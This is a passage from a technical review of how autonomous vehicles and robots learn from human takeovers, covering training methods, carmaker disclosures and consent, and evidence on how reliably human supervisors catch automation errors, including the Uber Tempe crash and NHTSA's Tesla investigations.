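|---|---|
| Full method | 81.4–81.5 |
| Only the 0.5-second shift | 75.3 |
| Shifts of up to 1.5 seconds | 75.9 |
| No random variations of the policy's paths | 73.2 |
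| Five random variations of each path instead of three | 78.6 |
| Scorer trained only to match recorded driving | 77.2 |
| Scorer trained on matching and preference pairs | 76.3 |
| Targets replaced without the time limit or minimum margin | 79.4 |

The full method's score varies slightly because hardware faults ruled out different scenes in different comparisons. Most of the benefit from shifting appeared only with the 2- and 2.5-second versions. This would make sense if drivers often reacted about two seconds late, but the study did not measure their delays or try longer shifts. The preference pairs, which resemble those in TakeAD, treat the recorded path as the better option, and that is often wrong when the driver reacted late. Removing the time limit and margin more than doubled the share of replaced targets but lowered success, so it seems better to leave most recordings unchanged.

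Some of these changes are large even though the researchers adjusted the settings only slightly. They also compared the settings on the same scenes they used for their main test, so the chosen combination may suit those scenes better than new ones.

The other traffic in the test replays its logged movements whatever the car does. A vehicle behind will not slow down if the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, and nobody gives way or brakes if the car pushes into a gap. This is a serious gap in the test because the safety of earlier manoeuvres depends partly on how other people respond. All the scenes also come from takeovers, so the test does not show whether ordinary driving got better or worse. None of the checks that Ren and colleagues name would catch a missed turning, although navigation was the most common problem in the logs. They report no road test of the new policy.

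The scorer was only moderately accurate. On separate recordings of good driving, the path it chose averaged 1.56 metres from the driver's, compared with 3.76 metres for the fixed rules and 0.33 metres for the best available candidate. Those recordings contained no takeovers, so they don't test how well the scorer judges the frames where its choices matter most.

### Learning from clumsy corrections

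Shifting a correction earlier does not help if the correction is poor. *ROVE* instead trains a value function to separate useful human actions from hesitation. It divides each takeover into an adaptation stage, in which the operator gets used to the robot's posture, and a recovery stage, in which the task moves forward again. The penalty is normally 1 for each step and 500 for a failed attempt. *ROVE* also applies the 500 penalty at the end of the adaptation stage, so everything up to that point counts as part of a failure and only the recovery counts as progress.

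An ordinary value function would average over good and clumsy recoveries, and so underestimate what the robot could achieve. *ROVE* weights errors by 0.7 when the estimate is too low and by 0.3 when it is too high. If half of the recordings from similar positions end with a total of −100 and half with −600, the average is −350, but the uneven weights give −250, because 0.7 × 150 = 0.3 × 350. With this higher standard, a mediocre correction is less likely to count as an improvement. *ROVE* labels the 30 per cent of actions with the highest advantage as positive, and the policy trains on the labels much as in RECAP. Unlike RECAP, *ROVE* can also label a human action as negative.

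Over three rounds, success rose from 45 to 80 per cent on the whiteboard task (20 trials per policy) and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent on the toaster task (30 trials per policy). For each task, the value function also learned from 180 videos of people doing the same job, and half of the videos showed failures, so better use of the takeovers may not be the only reason for the gains.

The boundary between the two stages seems to matter. In one comparison, moving the penalty from the end of the adaptation stage to the start of the takeover lowered success from 65 to 50 per cent, a difference of three trials out of 20. *ROVE* thus assumes that somebody can tell when the operator has stopped adjusting and started helping, and that at least some of the recorded recoveries are good, but not that every operator is an expert.

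*BEE* starts from the idea that people may be precise in some movements and careless in others. A large pretrained policy proposes an action, and a second network predicts how a person would correct it and how much such corrections vary. A small policy then learns by reinforcement to improve on the proposal, while training limits its departure from the predicted correction:

ρ = (1/D) Σᵢ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ 0.3.

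D is the number of action values, such as joint positions. For each value, aᵢ is the policy's choice, hᵢ is the predicted human choice and σᵢ is the predicted spread of human corrections. If the spread is 0.1 for one joint and 0.3 for another, the same departure from the predicted human choice counts nine times as much in the first joint. When an operator corrected a robot arm plugging in a phone charger, the spread differed about threefold between the most and least consistent of the arm's seven joints.

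| Task | Pretrained policy (%) | *BEE* (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0 | 85.0 |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7 | 90.0 |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3 | 90.0 |

Each figure is an average over three rounds of 20 trials. For the charger and the cloth, the trials covered only the final, most precise part of the task. Starting from the same policy, DAgger lowered success with the charger from 90 to 63.3 per cent, another case in which copying people's corrections made a policy worse. Treating the joints separately helped most on the snack packet, where the starting policy was weakest. *BEE* with a single limit for all joints did much worse than the full version there, but equally well on the charger, which was already easy.

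*BEE* allows for some inconsistency in people's corrections, but assumes that people are usually right where they are consistent. Random errors make the corrections vary, which loosens the limit on how far the policy can move from them. But if operators always react too late in the same way, their corrections will look reliable, and *BEE* will keep the policy close to them. Its estimates are also less reliable where there are few corrections, and the researchers leave tests with several operators for future work.

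## How are logged takeovers sorted and labelled, and what do carmakers disclose?

A recording of a takeover shows what the car did and what the driver did next, but not why the driver stepped in. To improve a policy with the recording, people or software must save it, decide whether the car was at fault, turn it into training data and check that the retrained policy is better than the old one. People used to do most of this work, but software now does much of it.

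### From a red light to a new policy

*DTCCL* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how a safety driver's takeover of an autonomous bus on a fixed route leads to an update. For example, the driver may intervene because the planner produces a path straight across a junction, even though the perception software has detected a red light. The bus is not end-to-end, because it has separate perception software, but an end-to-end policy would need the same steps.

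The driver only has to take control, and software on the bus records the takeover automatically. It requires 30 consecutive frames of autonomous driving followed by 20 of manual driving, so a brief touch of the controls does not count. It then logs the sensor data, the bus's motion and the driver's actions, and uploads them once enough takeovers have accumulated. The production cars that Ren and colleagues studied also record takeovers automatically. Software discarded recordings with missing sensor data or gaps in the driven path, which left just over four million frames, or about 360 for each of the 11,162 takeovers.

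How the driver takes over also affects what the log shows. The web page for Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists four ways to take over: pressing the brake, steering, pressing a scroll wheel and, in some cars, moving the gear stalk. Braking and steering are themselves corrections, but the other two only switch the system off, so the log has to continue for some time afterwards to show what the driver wanted.

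Many takeovers have nothing to do with the planner. The driver may simply want to drive for a while. To filter out such cases, Yang and colleagues replayed each takeover in a simulator with the planner in control, and kept only those in which the planner consistently failed. This left 756 failures.

Nobody labels these by hand. Software makes altered copies of the seconds before each takeover. In safe copies, the bus starts from a slightly different position or speed, or road users who don't affect it disappear. In unsafe copies, a braking vehicle appears ahead, for example, or the bus starts on a path to a collision. The network represents each situation as a list of numbers, and training pulls the original towards its safe copy and away from its unsafe one:

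loss = log(1 + exp((s(unsafe) − s(safe))/τ)),

where s is the similarity between a copy and the original, from −1 to 1, and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.1. If both similarities are 0.6, the loss is 0.69. If the safe copy scores 0.9 and the unsafe one 0.5, the loss is only 0.02. This is contrastive learning, and it teaches the network to distinguish situations that look alike but differ in danger. The planner also learns to imitate the driver's corrections, and a further term in the loss keeps it close to the previous version.

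The new planner replaces the old one only if it passes tests on both ordinary driving and past takeovers. Otherwise the buses keep the old planner and continue to collect data. Yang and colleagues tested the method in simulation on more than 2,500 scenarios from past takeovers:

| Planner | Overall score | Time-to-collision score | Progress score | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 44.6 | 42.9 | 41.1 | 61.3 |
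| Imitation of corrections | 51.5 | 60.0 | 44.5 | 60.9 |
| Imitation with safe copies | 51.2 | 60.7 | 37.7 | 61.0 |
| Full method | 69.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 | 58.7 |

Adding safe copies to imitation did not help, so the gain came from contrasting safe and unsafe situations. The collision score (higher is better) rose only from 94.6 to 96.5. Yang and colleagues report an overall improvement of 48.6 per cent, but their scores work out to 56 per cent over the original planner and 35 per cent over imitation of the corrections. They do not say whether the 756 training cases are among the test scenarios, and they report no takeover rates for buses running the new planner. They say the updates need no human supervision, but the safety drivers still supply every correction.

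### Finding the cause

Replaying a takeover can show that the planner fails, but not why. Engineers can find the cause themselves and add a rule to fix it. Cao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Driving Policy Continual Learning With One-Shot Disengagement Case*, point out that this takes a lot of work and that new rules may conflict with other driving functions.

Several of the same researchers later automated the search. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, assume that a policy tends to fail when another road user does something it has rarely met in training. Their software checks every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in the recording:

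1. A prediction model, trained on the policy's past driving, generates 1,000 positions the road user might reach one second later.
2. The software fits a probability distribution to these positions and checks where the road user actually went.
3. If that position has a probability below 0.01 per cent, the behaviour counts as unusual.
4. The cause starts at the first unusual moment and ends when the driver takes over.
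5. If nobody did anything unusual, the software treats the takeover as casual and discards it.

The software then builds a training scene around the cause. For example, a cyclist who was expected to give way may have sped up instead. In some practice runs, the simulated cyclist speeds up as recorded. In others, a behaviour model controls the cyclist from that moment on, so the cyclist may give way. Through reinforcement learning, the policy learns to handle the dangerous case without stopping for every cyclist.

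Zhou and colleagues analysed 2,843 disengagements from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. They rebuilt 100 cases of people rushing across the road and 100 of vehicles cutting in, using the CARLA simulator. The policy trained on no more than five cases of each type. The tests also included milder versions in which the other road user did nothing dangerous:

| Training scenes | Crossing: collisions (%) | Crossing: passed (%) | Cut-in: collisions (%) | Cut-in: passed (%) |
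|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay of the recording | 45 | 55 | 42 | 58 |
| Cause placed at a random moment | 12 | 49 | 35 | 50 |
| Cause found by DRARL | 0 | 82 | 6 | 81 |

In the remaining runs, the car got stuck. With DRARL this happened in 18 per cent of the crossing tests, so the policy was still too cautious at times. The policy hardly improved when the training scene began at the moment of the takeover, because the trouble had started earlier. Zhou and colleagues trained the policy in the simulator and gave it the positions and speeds of other road users instead of images, so these results do not show that any robotaxi drove better.

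The evidence on discarding casual takeovers is weaker. Zhou and colleagues used 2,400 frames of ordinary driving in place of real casual takeovers, and the software correctly found no cause in 92.5 per cent of them. Ignoring road users more than 20 metres away raised this to 99.7 per cent. But a driver may take over for no good reason just as a cyclist does something odd, and this test doesn't cover that case.

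DRARL can also discard real failures. At the red light, no other road user did anything unusual, so DRARL would classify the bus driver's takeover as casual. It would do the same with most missed turnings, even though navigation problems were the largest group in Ren and colleagues' logs. Replaying the takeover catches both kinds of failure, but may miss those that happen only sometimes. A developer could use replay to decide which takeovers to keep and DRARL to find where the problem began.

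### Putting the mistake into words

SimLingo, the driving model that *RoG-DAgger* tested, generates a short text with an action and a reason, then produces a path that depends on that text. This allows training on the moments before a takeover, when there is no expert action to copy. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called TakeVLA.

As in TakeAD, the expert is a rule-based program. It takes over for 2.5 seconds in three situations: the policy has failed for half a second to slow down behind another vehicle, a collision is less than a second away, or the car is stuck after missing a chance to change lanes. The reason for the takeover determines the new text label. If a collision is close, an instruction to slow down behind a vehicle becomes an instruction to stop immediately. The frames from the second before the takeover get the same kind of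 label:

loss = text loss + (1 − m) × action loss,

where m is 1 for frames before the takeover and 0 for all others. The model therefore learns what text to produce in that second, while its driving changes only through the link between text and path. In a last stage, the model practises in two-second reconstructions of the takeovers, with rewards for staying close to the expert's path and avoiding collisions.

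Gao and colleagues added these elements one at a time in the first round of training, and tested each version on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive:

| Training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully (%) | Average time to collision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimLingo | 84.8 | 64.8 | 7.23 |
| Takeovers added | 86.2 | 68.5 | 7.56 |
| More urgent text labels added | 86.7 | 68.0 | 7.53 |
| Labels before the takeover added | 87.3 | 68.4 | 7.99 |
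| Practice in reconstructed scenes added | 87.8 | 68.8 | 8.16 |

The labels before the takeover increased the average time to collision by almost half a second, but added less than one successful route in 220. They seem to make the car keep a greater distance, but not to help it handle many situations that it couldn't handle before. Most of the gain in successful routes came from the takeovers themselves. After three rounds, the model completed 73.7 per cent of routes successfully.

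The model performed best when the text-labelled takeover data made up 20 per cent of its training samples. Performance fell as that share rose and was worst when the model trained only on this data, which is further evidence that corrections can crowd out ordinary driving.

The reason for a program's takeover is always known, but a human driver's reason isn't recorded unless somebody asks or infers it. *CoReVLA* (2025) comes closer to normal use by having people supervise a driving VLA in a simulator that surrounds them with projected images, then training the model on their takeovers.

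Robot operators can simply state the reason. In *OopsieRecover*, the operator corrects the arm, describes the intended behaviour in a sentence and assigns the correction to a type. A vision-language model turns this into a cost:

cost = gate × (violation + λ × task term).

The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 when it does not. The violation measures how far the robot departs from what the operator wanted. The task term keeps the robot making progress on the task, and λ is that term's weight. If the operator says to keep a mug upright while placing it, the gate might be 1 near the plate and the violation might be the mug's tilt.

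The formula fits the recorded interventions only if the average violation, counted only while the gate is 1, is higher before the takeover than during the correction. Otherwise, the model has to revise the formula. The software also sets a threshold at the lowest violation recorded just before the takeovers. If the mug tilted by 12, 20 and 31 degrees just before three takeovers, the software will step in when the tilt exceeds 12 degrees. If the operator reacts late, the recorded tilts are larger, so the robot will also correct itself late.

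In a simulated coffee-machine task, *OopsieRecover* reached 84 per cent success after eight corrections, against 28 per cent for a policy retrained with HG-DAgger. The paper is inconsistent about whether HG-DAgger had the same number of corrections or three times as many. In another test, one correction about avoiding the machine's steam handle prevented the collision in all ten new scenes. On real robots, after three to six corrections per task, *OopsieRecover* completed an average of 61.0 per cent of the task stages, compared with 35.1 per cent for the next-best method. The simulated results probably overstate the method's performance, because it predicted the effects of possible movements using the simulator's own physics. Its cost functions also do not directly represent contact forces, such as how hard the gripper squeezes.

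### What a label, a sentence and a correction contain

A cause label contains little information. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. On average, a label contains

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

bits, where pᵢ is the share of takeovers in category i. In Ren and colleagues' logs, navigation, lane changes, obstacles and everything else made up 35.8, 33.5, 22.3 and 8.4 per cent of the problems, which gives about 1.8 bits. A six-second path at ten points per second contains 120 numbers. Most of them follow closely from their neighbours, but they still specify the movement far more precisely than any label.

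However, a more precise annotation isn't always easier to reuse:

| Annotation | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cause label, such as "lane change" | Which takeovers belong together | What the car should have done |
| Cause located in time, as in DRARL | Who caused the trouble and when it began | What the car should have done |
| Sentence | What mattered and when it may matter again | The exact movement |
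| Full correction | One way out of this particular situation | Which part of the movement mattered |

If a driver steers half a metre to the left, the recording doesn't show whether they were avoiding a cyclist or a pothole. A sentence of explanation can give the reason, but not how sharply to steer. *OopsieRecover* combines the two, and it outperformed imitation most clearly in scenes that differed from those where people had made the corrections. None of these studies compares all four annotations on the same takeovers, so it is unclear which would give a carmaker the most improvement for its money.

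### Testing the update against the old policy

An update may fix the recorded failures and still make the car drive worse. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two trained planners on seven groups of recorded driving scenarios, one after another. Across 24 series of updates, no final version measurably improved on the original in closed-loop simulation. For one planner, the closed-loop score fell in all 12 series, including the 6 in which the open-loop error decreased.

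A single average can also hide new failures. In one series, the original planner passed 32 of 56 scenarios. After a full retraining, it failed 19 of those 32 and passed four that it had failed before. Mixing in stored samples from earlier groups usually limited these losses. Training on all the groups at once recovered much of the loss but did not beat the original planner's score. The study suggests that developers should test a new version on every scenario that the current one passes before replacing it. It does not prove that updates from takeovers fail, because the planners did not use camera images and the recordings showed ordinary human driving.

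Repeated updates can also work well. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes field tests in which a vehicle went through nine cycles of driving, expert takeovers and retraining. When an obstacle cut in from the side, the expert usually stopped abruptly. The retrained policy gradually learned to pass behind the obstacle instead, so it did more than copy the expert. This result covers only one scenario and gives little evidence of whether the policy kept its other skills.

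### What companies have said and shown

A company can use takeovers as triggers for collecting recordings, which people or software then label like any other data. It can also use the driver's actions as training targets.

In a 2019 interview with the investment firm ARK Invest, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed that the car saved and uploaded information whenever somebody took over from Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He said Tesla was getting good at using this information without human labelling, because a person who drove through a junction was teaching Autopilot what to do. A 2022 University of Texas presentation on the work of Kelly and colleagues quotes Musk as saying that "the customers are training the system on how to drive".

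In these remarks, Musk makes a claim about training targets but does not explain how Tesla filtered the takeovers or how much they improved the system. His other statements from the time are also a reason for caution. *Tesla's Self-Driving Cars Are Almost Ready to Pick You Up* (Newcomb, 2019) reports that Musk predicted in an ARK Invest podcast that Tesla would have the technology for a fully self-driving car by the end of that year. On its web page, Tesla still tells drivers that the system does not make the car autonomous. It also promises continuous improvement through software updates, but does not link this to takeovers in its instructions for using the system.

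Papers with authors from industry give more technical detail:

| Company and source | Where the takeovers came from | How the researchers used them |
|---|---|---|
| Changan: Ren and colleagues | Production cars with drivers or safety testers | Training targets, partly rewritten |
| Dongfeng: Yang and colleagues | Autonomous buses with safety drivers | Training targets and altered scenes |
| Didi: Zhou and colleagues | Robotaxi road tests | Scenes for practice, with no copying of the driver |
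| Xiaomi: Gao and colleagues | A program in a simulator | Training targets and text labels |
| Wayve: Kendall and colleagues | A test car with a safety driver | Reward for distance driven without a takeover |

One of Ren's co-authors has a Changan email address, which suggests but does not prove that the cars were Changan's. Several of Yang's co-authors work for Dongfeng companies, and two of Zhou's also work for Didi, a ride-hailing company. Gao did the work as an intern at Xiaomi. Kendall and colleagues worked at Wayve, a British company, when they ran their 2018 experiment.

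Ren and colleagues provide the best evidence that takeovers from production cars have been used as training targets, because they describe both the recording system and the retraining. But the study includes no road test of the retrained policy, so it shows only that a carmaker's logs can support this kind of training, not that customers have received a policy trained this way.

### Do drivers know and agree?

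Tesla drivers must read through user agreements on the car's touchscreen before they can switch on Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Accepting an agreement may give a company permission to use data, but it does not show that the driver understood how the data would be used. A driver may expect the car to save a recording in case of an accident without realising that the company could also use it to train other cars to steer. Musk made the idea public in an interview with an investment firm, which is a poor way to inform customers.

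Meaningful consent would distinguish between recording a takeover, uploading it and training on it, and would let drivers refuse training without losing the system. Such consent matters most for customers, since safety drivers are paid to take over. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues describe what the drivers knew about how their takeovers would be used.

The cameras also record other road users, who have no chance to agree. Zhou and colleagues removed sensitive information when they rebuilt their cases in the simulator. Removing it is easier for a policy that uses only positions and speeds than for an end-to-end policy, which learns from the images.

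Consent to the use of corrections would not cover all the training data either, because methods such as EIL also learn from the absence of a takeover. A driver who lets a clumsy lane change pass may have been tolerant or slow to react, and would probably be surprised to learn that this was treated as approval.

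## How reliably do people catch a machine's mistakes?

To catch a machine's mistake, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, judge whether the machine will deal with it, decide to take over, and then steer or brake well enough to help. The chance of a catch is therefore a product:

P(catch) = P(notice) × P(judge) × P(decide) × P(act),

where each term is the chance of completing that step in time, given that the earlier ones went well. A person who manages each step 95 per cent of the time catches only about 81 per cent of mistakes.

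The car also keeps moving during every step. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), it travels 60 metres in two seconds. Suppose a stationary lorry comes into view 150 metres ahead and the car does not slow down on its own. If the driver brakes after two seconds, 90 metres remain. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres, so the car stops 15 metres short of the lorry. If the driver brakes after three seconds, 60 metres remain, and the car hits the lorry at √(30² − 2 × 6 × 60), or about 13 metres per second.

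Judging when to brake is harder for a supervisor than for an ordinary driver, because the supervisor has to guess whether the machine is about to do it. People who supervised simulated cars for Zhu and colleagues sometimes waited to see whether the car would brake, which also meant that the corrections used as training data came late.

Waiting can even be reasonable. If p is the chance of a crash, taking over is worthwhile when

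p × (cost of a crash) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless takeover).

If a crash is 99 times as bad as a needless takeover, the supervisor should take over once the chance of a crash without a takeover exceeds 1 per cent. But someone who has seen the car brake in time on several hundred similar occasions may well put the chance lower than that, and so start to react late when the car fails.

### Why watching is harder than doing

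*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a person, who must also monitor the automation. Bainbridge cites laboratory research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. This research suggests that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on something for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

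NVIDIA's later steering network needed a takeover about every 500 kilometres on highways. At 100 km/h, that is once every five hours, ten times as long as the half-hour or so that Bainbridge says people can stay attentive to a dial on which little happens. The comparison is rough because a road gives a driver far more to look at than a dial does, but the mistakes the driver is watching for are just as rare.

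Vigilance fades with time on the task, but people also become complacent because they trust the system. When it has worked well for weeks, it seems to need less checking, so they put less effort into monitoring it and their minds wander. Bainbridge expected operators to monitor badly once the automation had performed acceptably for a long time.

A supervisor who notices a fault may still be poorly prepared to deal with it. Manual skills decline without use, and Bainbridge warns that a once-experienced operator who takes over may make the process swing back and forth around its target. Operators who take over also lack a feel for the current situation. In manually controlled plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop that feel, but a driver who has to take over suddenly has a second or two.

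Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. A car that steers against a slowly failing tyre, for example, may seem normal until it suddenly leaves its lane. Bainbridge therefore argues that automatic systems should fail obviously. She recommends alarms for rare events, regular manual practice and simulator training. She also points out that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice.

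### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself while an employee sat at the wheel to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

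The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away and the car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. The operator looked down towards the centre console six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

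An attentive driver who took two seconds to respond would have travelled 40 of the 107 metres before braking and needed about 33 more to stop. The NTSB likewise concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The operator was looking down for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds. It came one lap before her last glance, on the same stretch of road, and nothing happened. Records showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation.

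Uber had trained her for three weeks, including practice on a closed track with motorised dummies as pedestrians, and she had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that the system was switching off. She took control three seconds later, recorded the event and soon switched the system back on. She could evidently respond to an alarm, but the car gave her no useful warning of its later mistake.

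The Uber crash fits the idea that attention declines over months of use, but does not prove it. The operator had joined Uber in June 2017 and had been assigned to work alone since late October. Recordings from the cameras facing her might have shown whether she looked away more often over time, but the NTSB found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any of them before the crash.

Uber had also left her as almost the only protection. Its system switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever it took control of the car. When the software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited a second before responding because the car needed to brake harder than the system was designed to allow. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking on, using 20 versions of the pedestrian's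 movements. The braking prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

Supervision at Uber did not usually end this way. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across all its test sites, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the other four, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. These figures suggest that supervision mostly worked, but they don't separate the trips on which an operator caught a mistake from those on which the car made none.

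### What Tesla crashes reveal about drivers

The largest set of evidence on ordinary drivers comes from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its report *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was initially thought to have been in use. NHTSA set aside 489 of them for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault. Of the remaining 467, 211 were frontal collisions that an attentive driver could have avoided or made less severe, 145 happened on slippery roads, and 111 happened after the driver accidentally disengaged Autopilot's steering.

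In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA estimated how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of the frontal collisions:

| Time visible before impact | Crashes | Share | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% | 300 m or more |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% | 150 to 300 m |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% | 60 to 150 m |
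| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% | Less than 60 m |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond, enough to stop for the lorry in the earlier example. Data on the driver's response were available for 135 crashes. In 82 per cent of them, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all, and in 78 per cent the driver steered that late or not at all. Most of these drivers either did not notice the hazard or did not decide to respond until it was too late.

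NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on drivers with very few limits on how they used Autopilot. It also criticised Autopilot's steering, which resisted drivers who tried to adjust the car's course and switched off if they persisted, while the other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested paused and then resumed. This design discourages small corrections, which might otherwise keep a driver involved.

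These figures do not show how often drivers miss mistakes, because a driver who brakes in time has no crash to report. Measuring a catch rate would also require recordings of ordinary trips, with a count of the errors that drivers corrected.

The figures also may not apply to end-to-end driving. NHTSA's analysis covered crashes up to August 2023, and Nebot and Berrio Perez date Tesla's first fully end-to-end version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) to 2024. NHTSA also set aside 489 crashes, including the 75 that involved an earlier test version of FSD. A more capable system should make fewer mistakes, but drivers also have more reason to trust it.

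Tesla claims that cars using FSD (Supervised) have seven times fewer collisions. If so, drivers and software do well together, but we can't tell from this claim how much is due to the drivers. Tesla's records may also be incomplete. During the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA found that the company mostly received data on crashes in which airbags or similar devices had gone off. Airbags go off in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police.

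### Where the investigations stand

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to improve Autopilot's warnings and checks on drivers. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the changes were adequate, after finding 20 crashes in updated cars, none with a recorded injury (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Drivers had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse it. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) lists no outcome of the investigation as of October 2026.

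NHTSA is also investigating FSD itself. In March 2026, it advanced an inquiry into how FSD performs in poor visibility, which covers about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA (2026) found that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system either failed to detect that its cameras had a poor view or warned the driver too late. FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Bainbridge had asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working. On a foggy road, the driver has to notice, but may have been relying on the alarm. A separate inquiry into traffic violations by cars using FSD opened in October 2025.

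Crashes have continued, though their causes are often unclear. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers. According to Digital Trends, the driver reportedly told investigators he was asleep with FSD on, but they have not confirmed that it was active. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths and noted that redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn.

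A report that a driver was using FSD also doesn't establish who was controlling the car at the moment of impact. In July 2026, NTSB investigators found that the driver in a fatal Tesla crash had overridden the system (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

### Do checks on the driver work?

The easiest remedy is to warn people against complacency, as Tesla does with drivers, but research on vigilance gives little reason to think that people can follow such advice for hours.

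Hands-on checks require drivers to keep touching the steering wheel, but they cannot detect where drivers are looking. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes 11 crashes into emergency scenes in which data showed the drivers' hands on the wheel. None of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although footage showed that the emergency vehicles were visible for an average of eight seconds. Nine of the 11 cars gave no alert about the driver's attention until the last minute, and four gave none at all. These crashes are good evidence that hands-on checks are not enough, but they do not show that the checks are useless, because there is no comparison with cars that lack them.

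Gaze monitoring uses a camera to check where the driver is looking, which is a more direct measure of attention. An alarm triggered by three seconds of looking down would have sounded seven times in the three minutes before the Tempe crash, the last time about three seconds before impact. If the operator had taken two seconds to respond, she would have had about 20 metres left to brake, enough to slow the car but not to stop it. The earlier alarms might have helped more, by getting her to put the phone away or Uber to take her off the road.

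However, cameras can also miss inattentive drivers. Digital Trends reports that a cabin camera has been Tesla's main way of monitoring drivers since 2024. According to Tesla's manual, this monitoring does not work if something covers the camera, if the light is poor, or if sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. When NHTSA tested the recall update, it found that covering the camera made no difference to when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Even a working camera measures only gaze, so it can miss a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

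Drivers also defeat the cameras on purpose. EcoloAuto's *Somnolence détectée, FSD suggéré* (2026) describes a US congressman's letter about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. Some drivers said they had fooled the camera by wearing sunglasses or covering it. The congressman also objects to Tesla's message to drowsy drivers, "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", because it directs them to a system that requires an alert supervisor. The videos show that such misuse is possible, but are little evidence of how common it is.

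By the end of 2025, the Autopilot update had reached 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or nearly 99 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't show whether drivers pay more attention. The 20 crashes that NHTSA found in updated cars don't show this either, because nobody can tell whether the crash rate went up or down without knowing how far those cars had driven.

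Trained safety drivers should do better than customers, since supervising is their job and their employer can watch them, but this helps little if the employer rarely checks, as happened at Uber. The company told operators to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake, and banned phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed recordings and caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, then dismissed nine and retrained the others. But the reviews were infrequent and usually followed a report. Nobody had reported the operator in Tempe, who had received an award from Uber for good performance.

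Until autumn 2017, each Uber car carried two people, one at the wheel and one recording unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that Cruise, a rival, used two people per car. After the crash, Uber went back to two and made the second person responsible for monitoring the road as well.

If two people each miss 10 per cent of mistakes independently, together they miss only 1 per cent. But they see the same reassuring behaviour from the car, and each may rely on the other. If the second person misses half of what the first misses, the pair misses 5 per cent. A second person may also discourage the first from using a phone, which could matter more than having someone else watch for mistakes. Uber's return to two-person crews does not show how much a second person helps, because Uber also cut the top speed to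 25 miles per hour, limited testing to a one-mile loop and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

Of the remedies Uber could have used, automatic braking has the most direct evidence that it could have helped in the Tempe crash, though that evidence comes from simulations. Automatic braking does not require the supervisor to notice anything.

### Stopping an arm and catching a car

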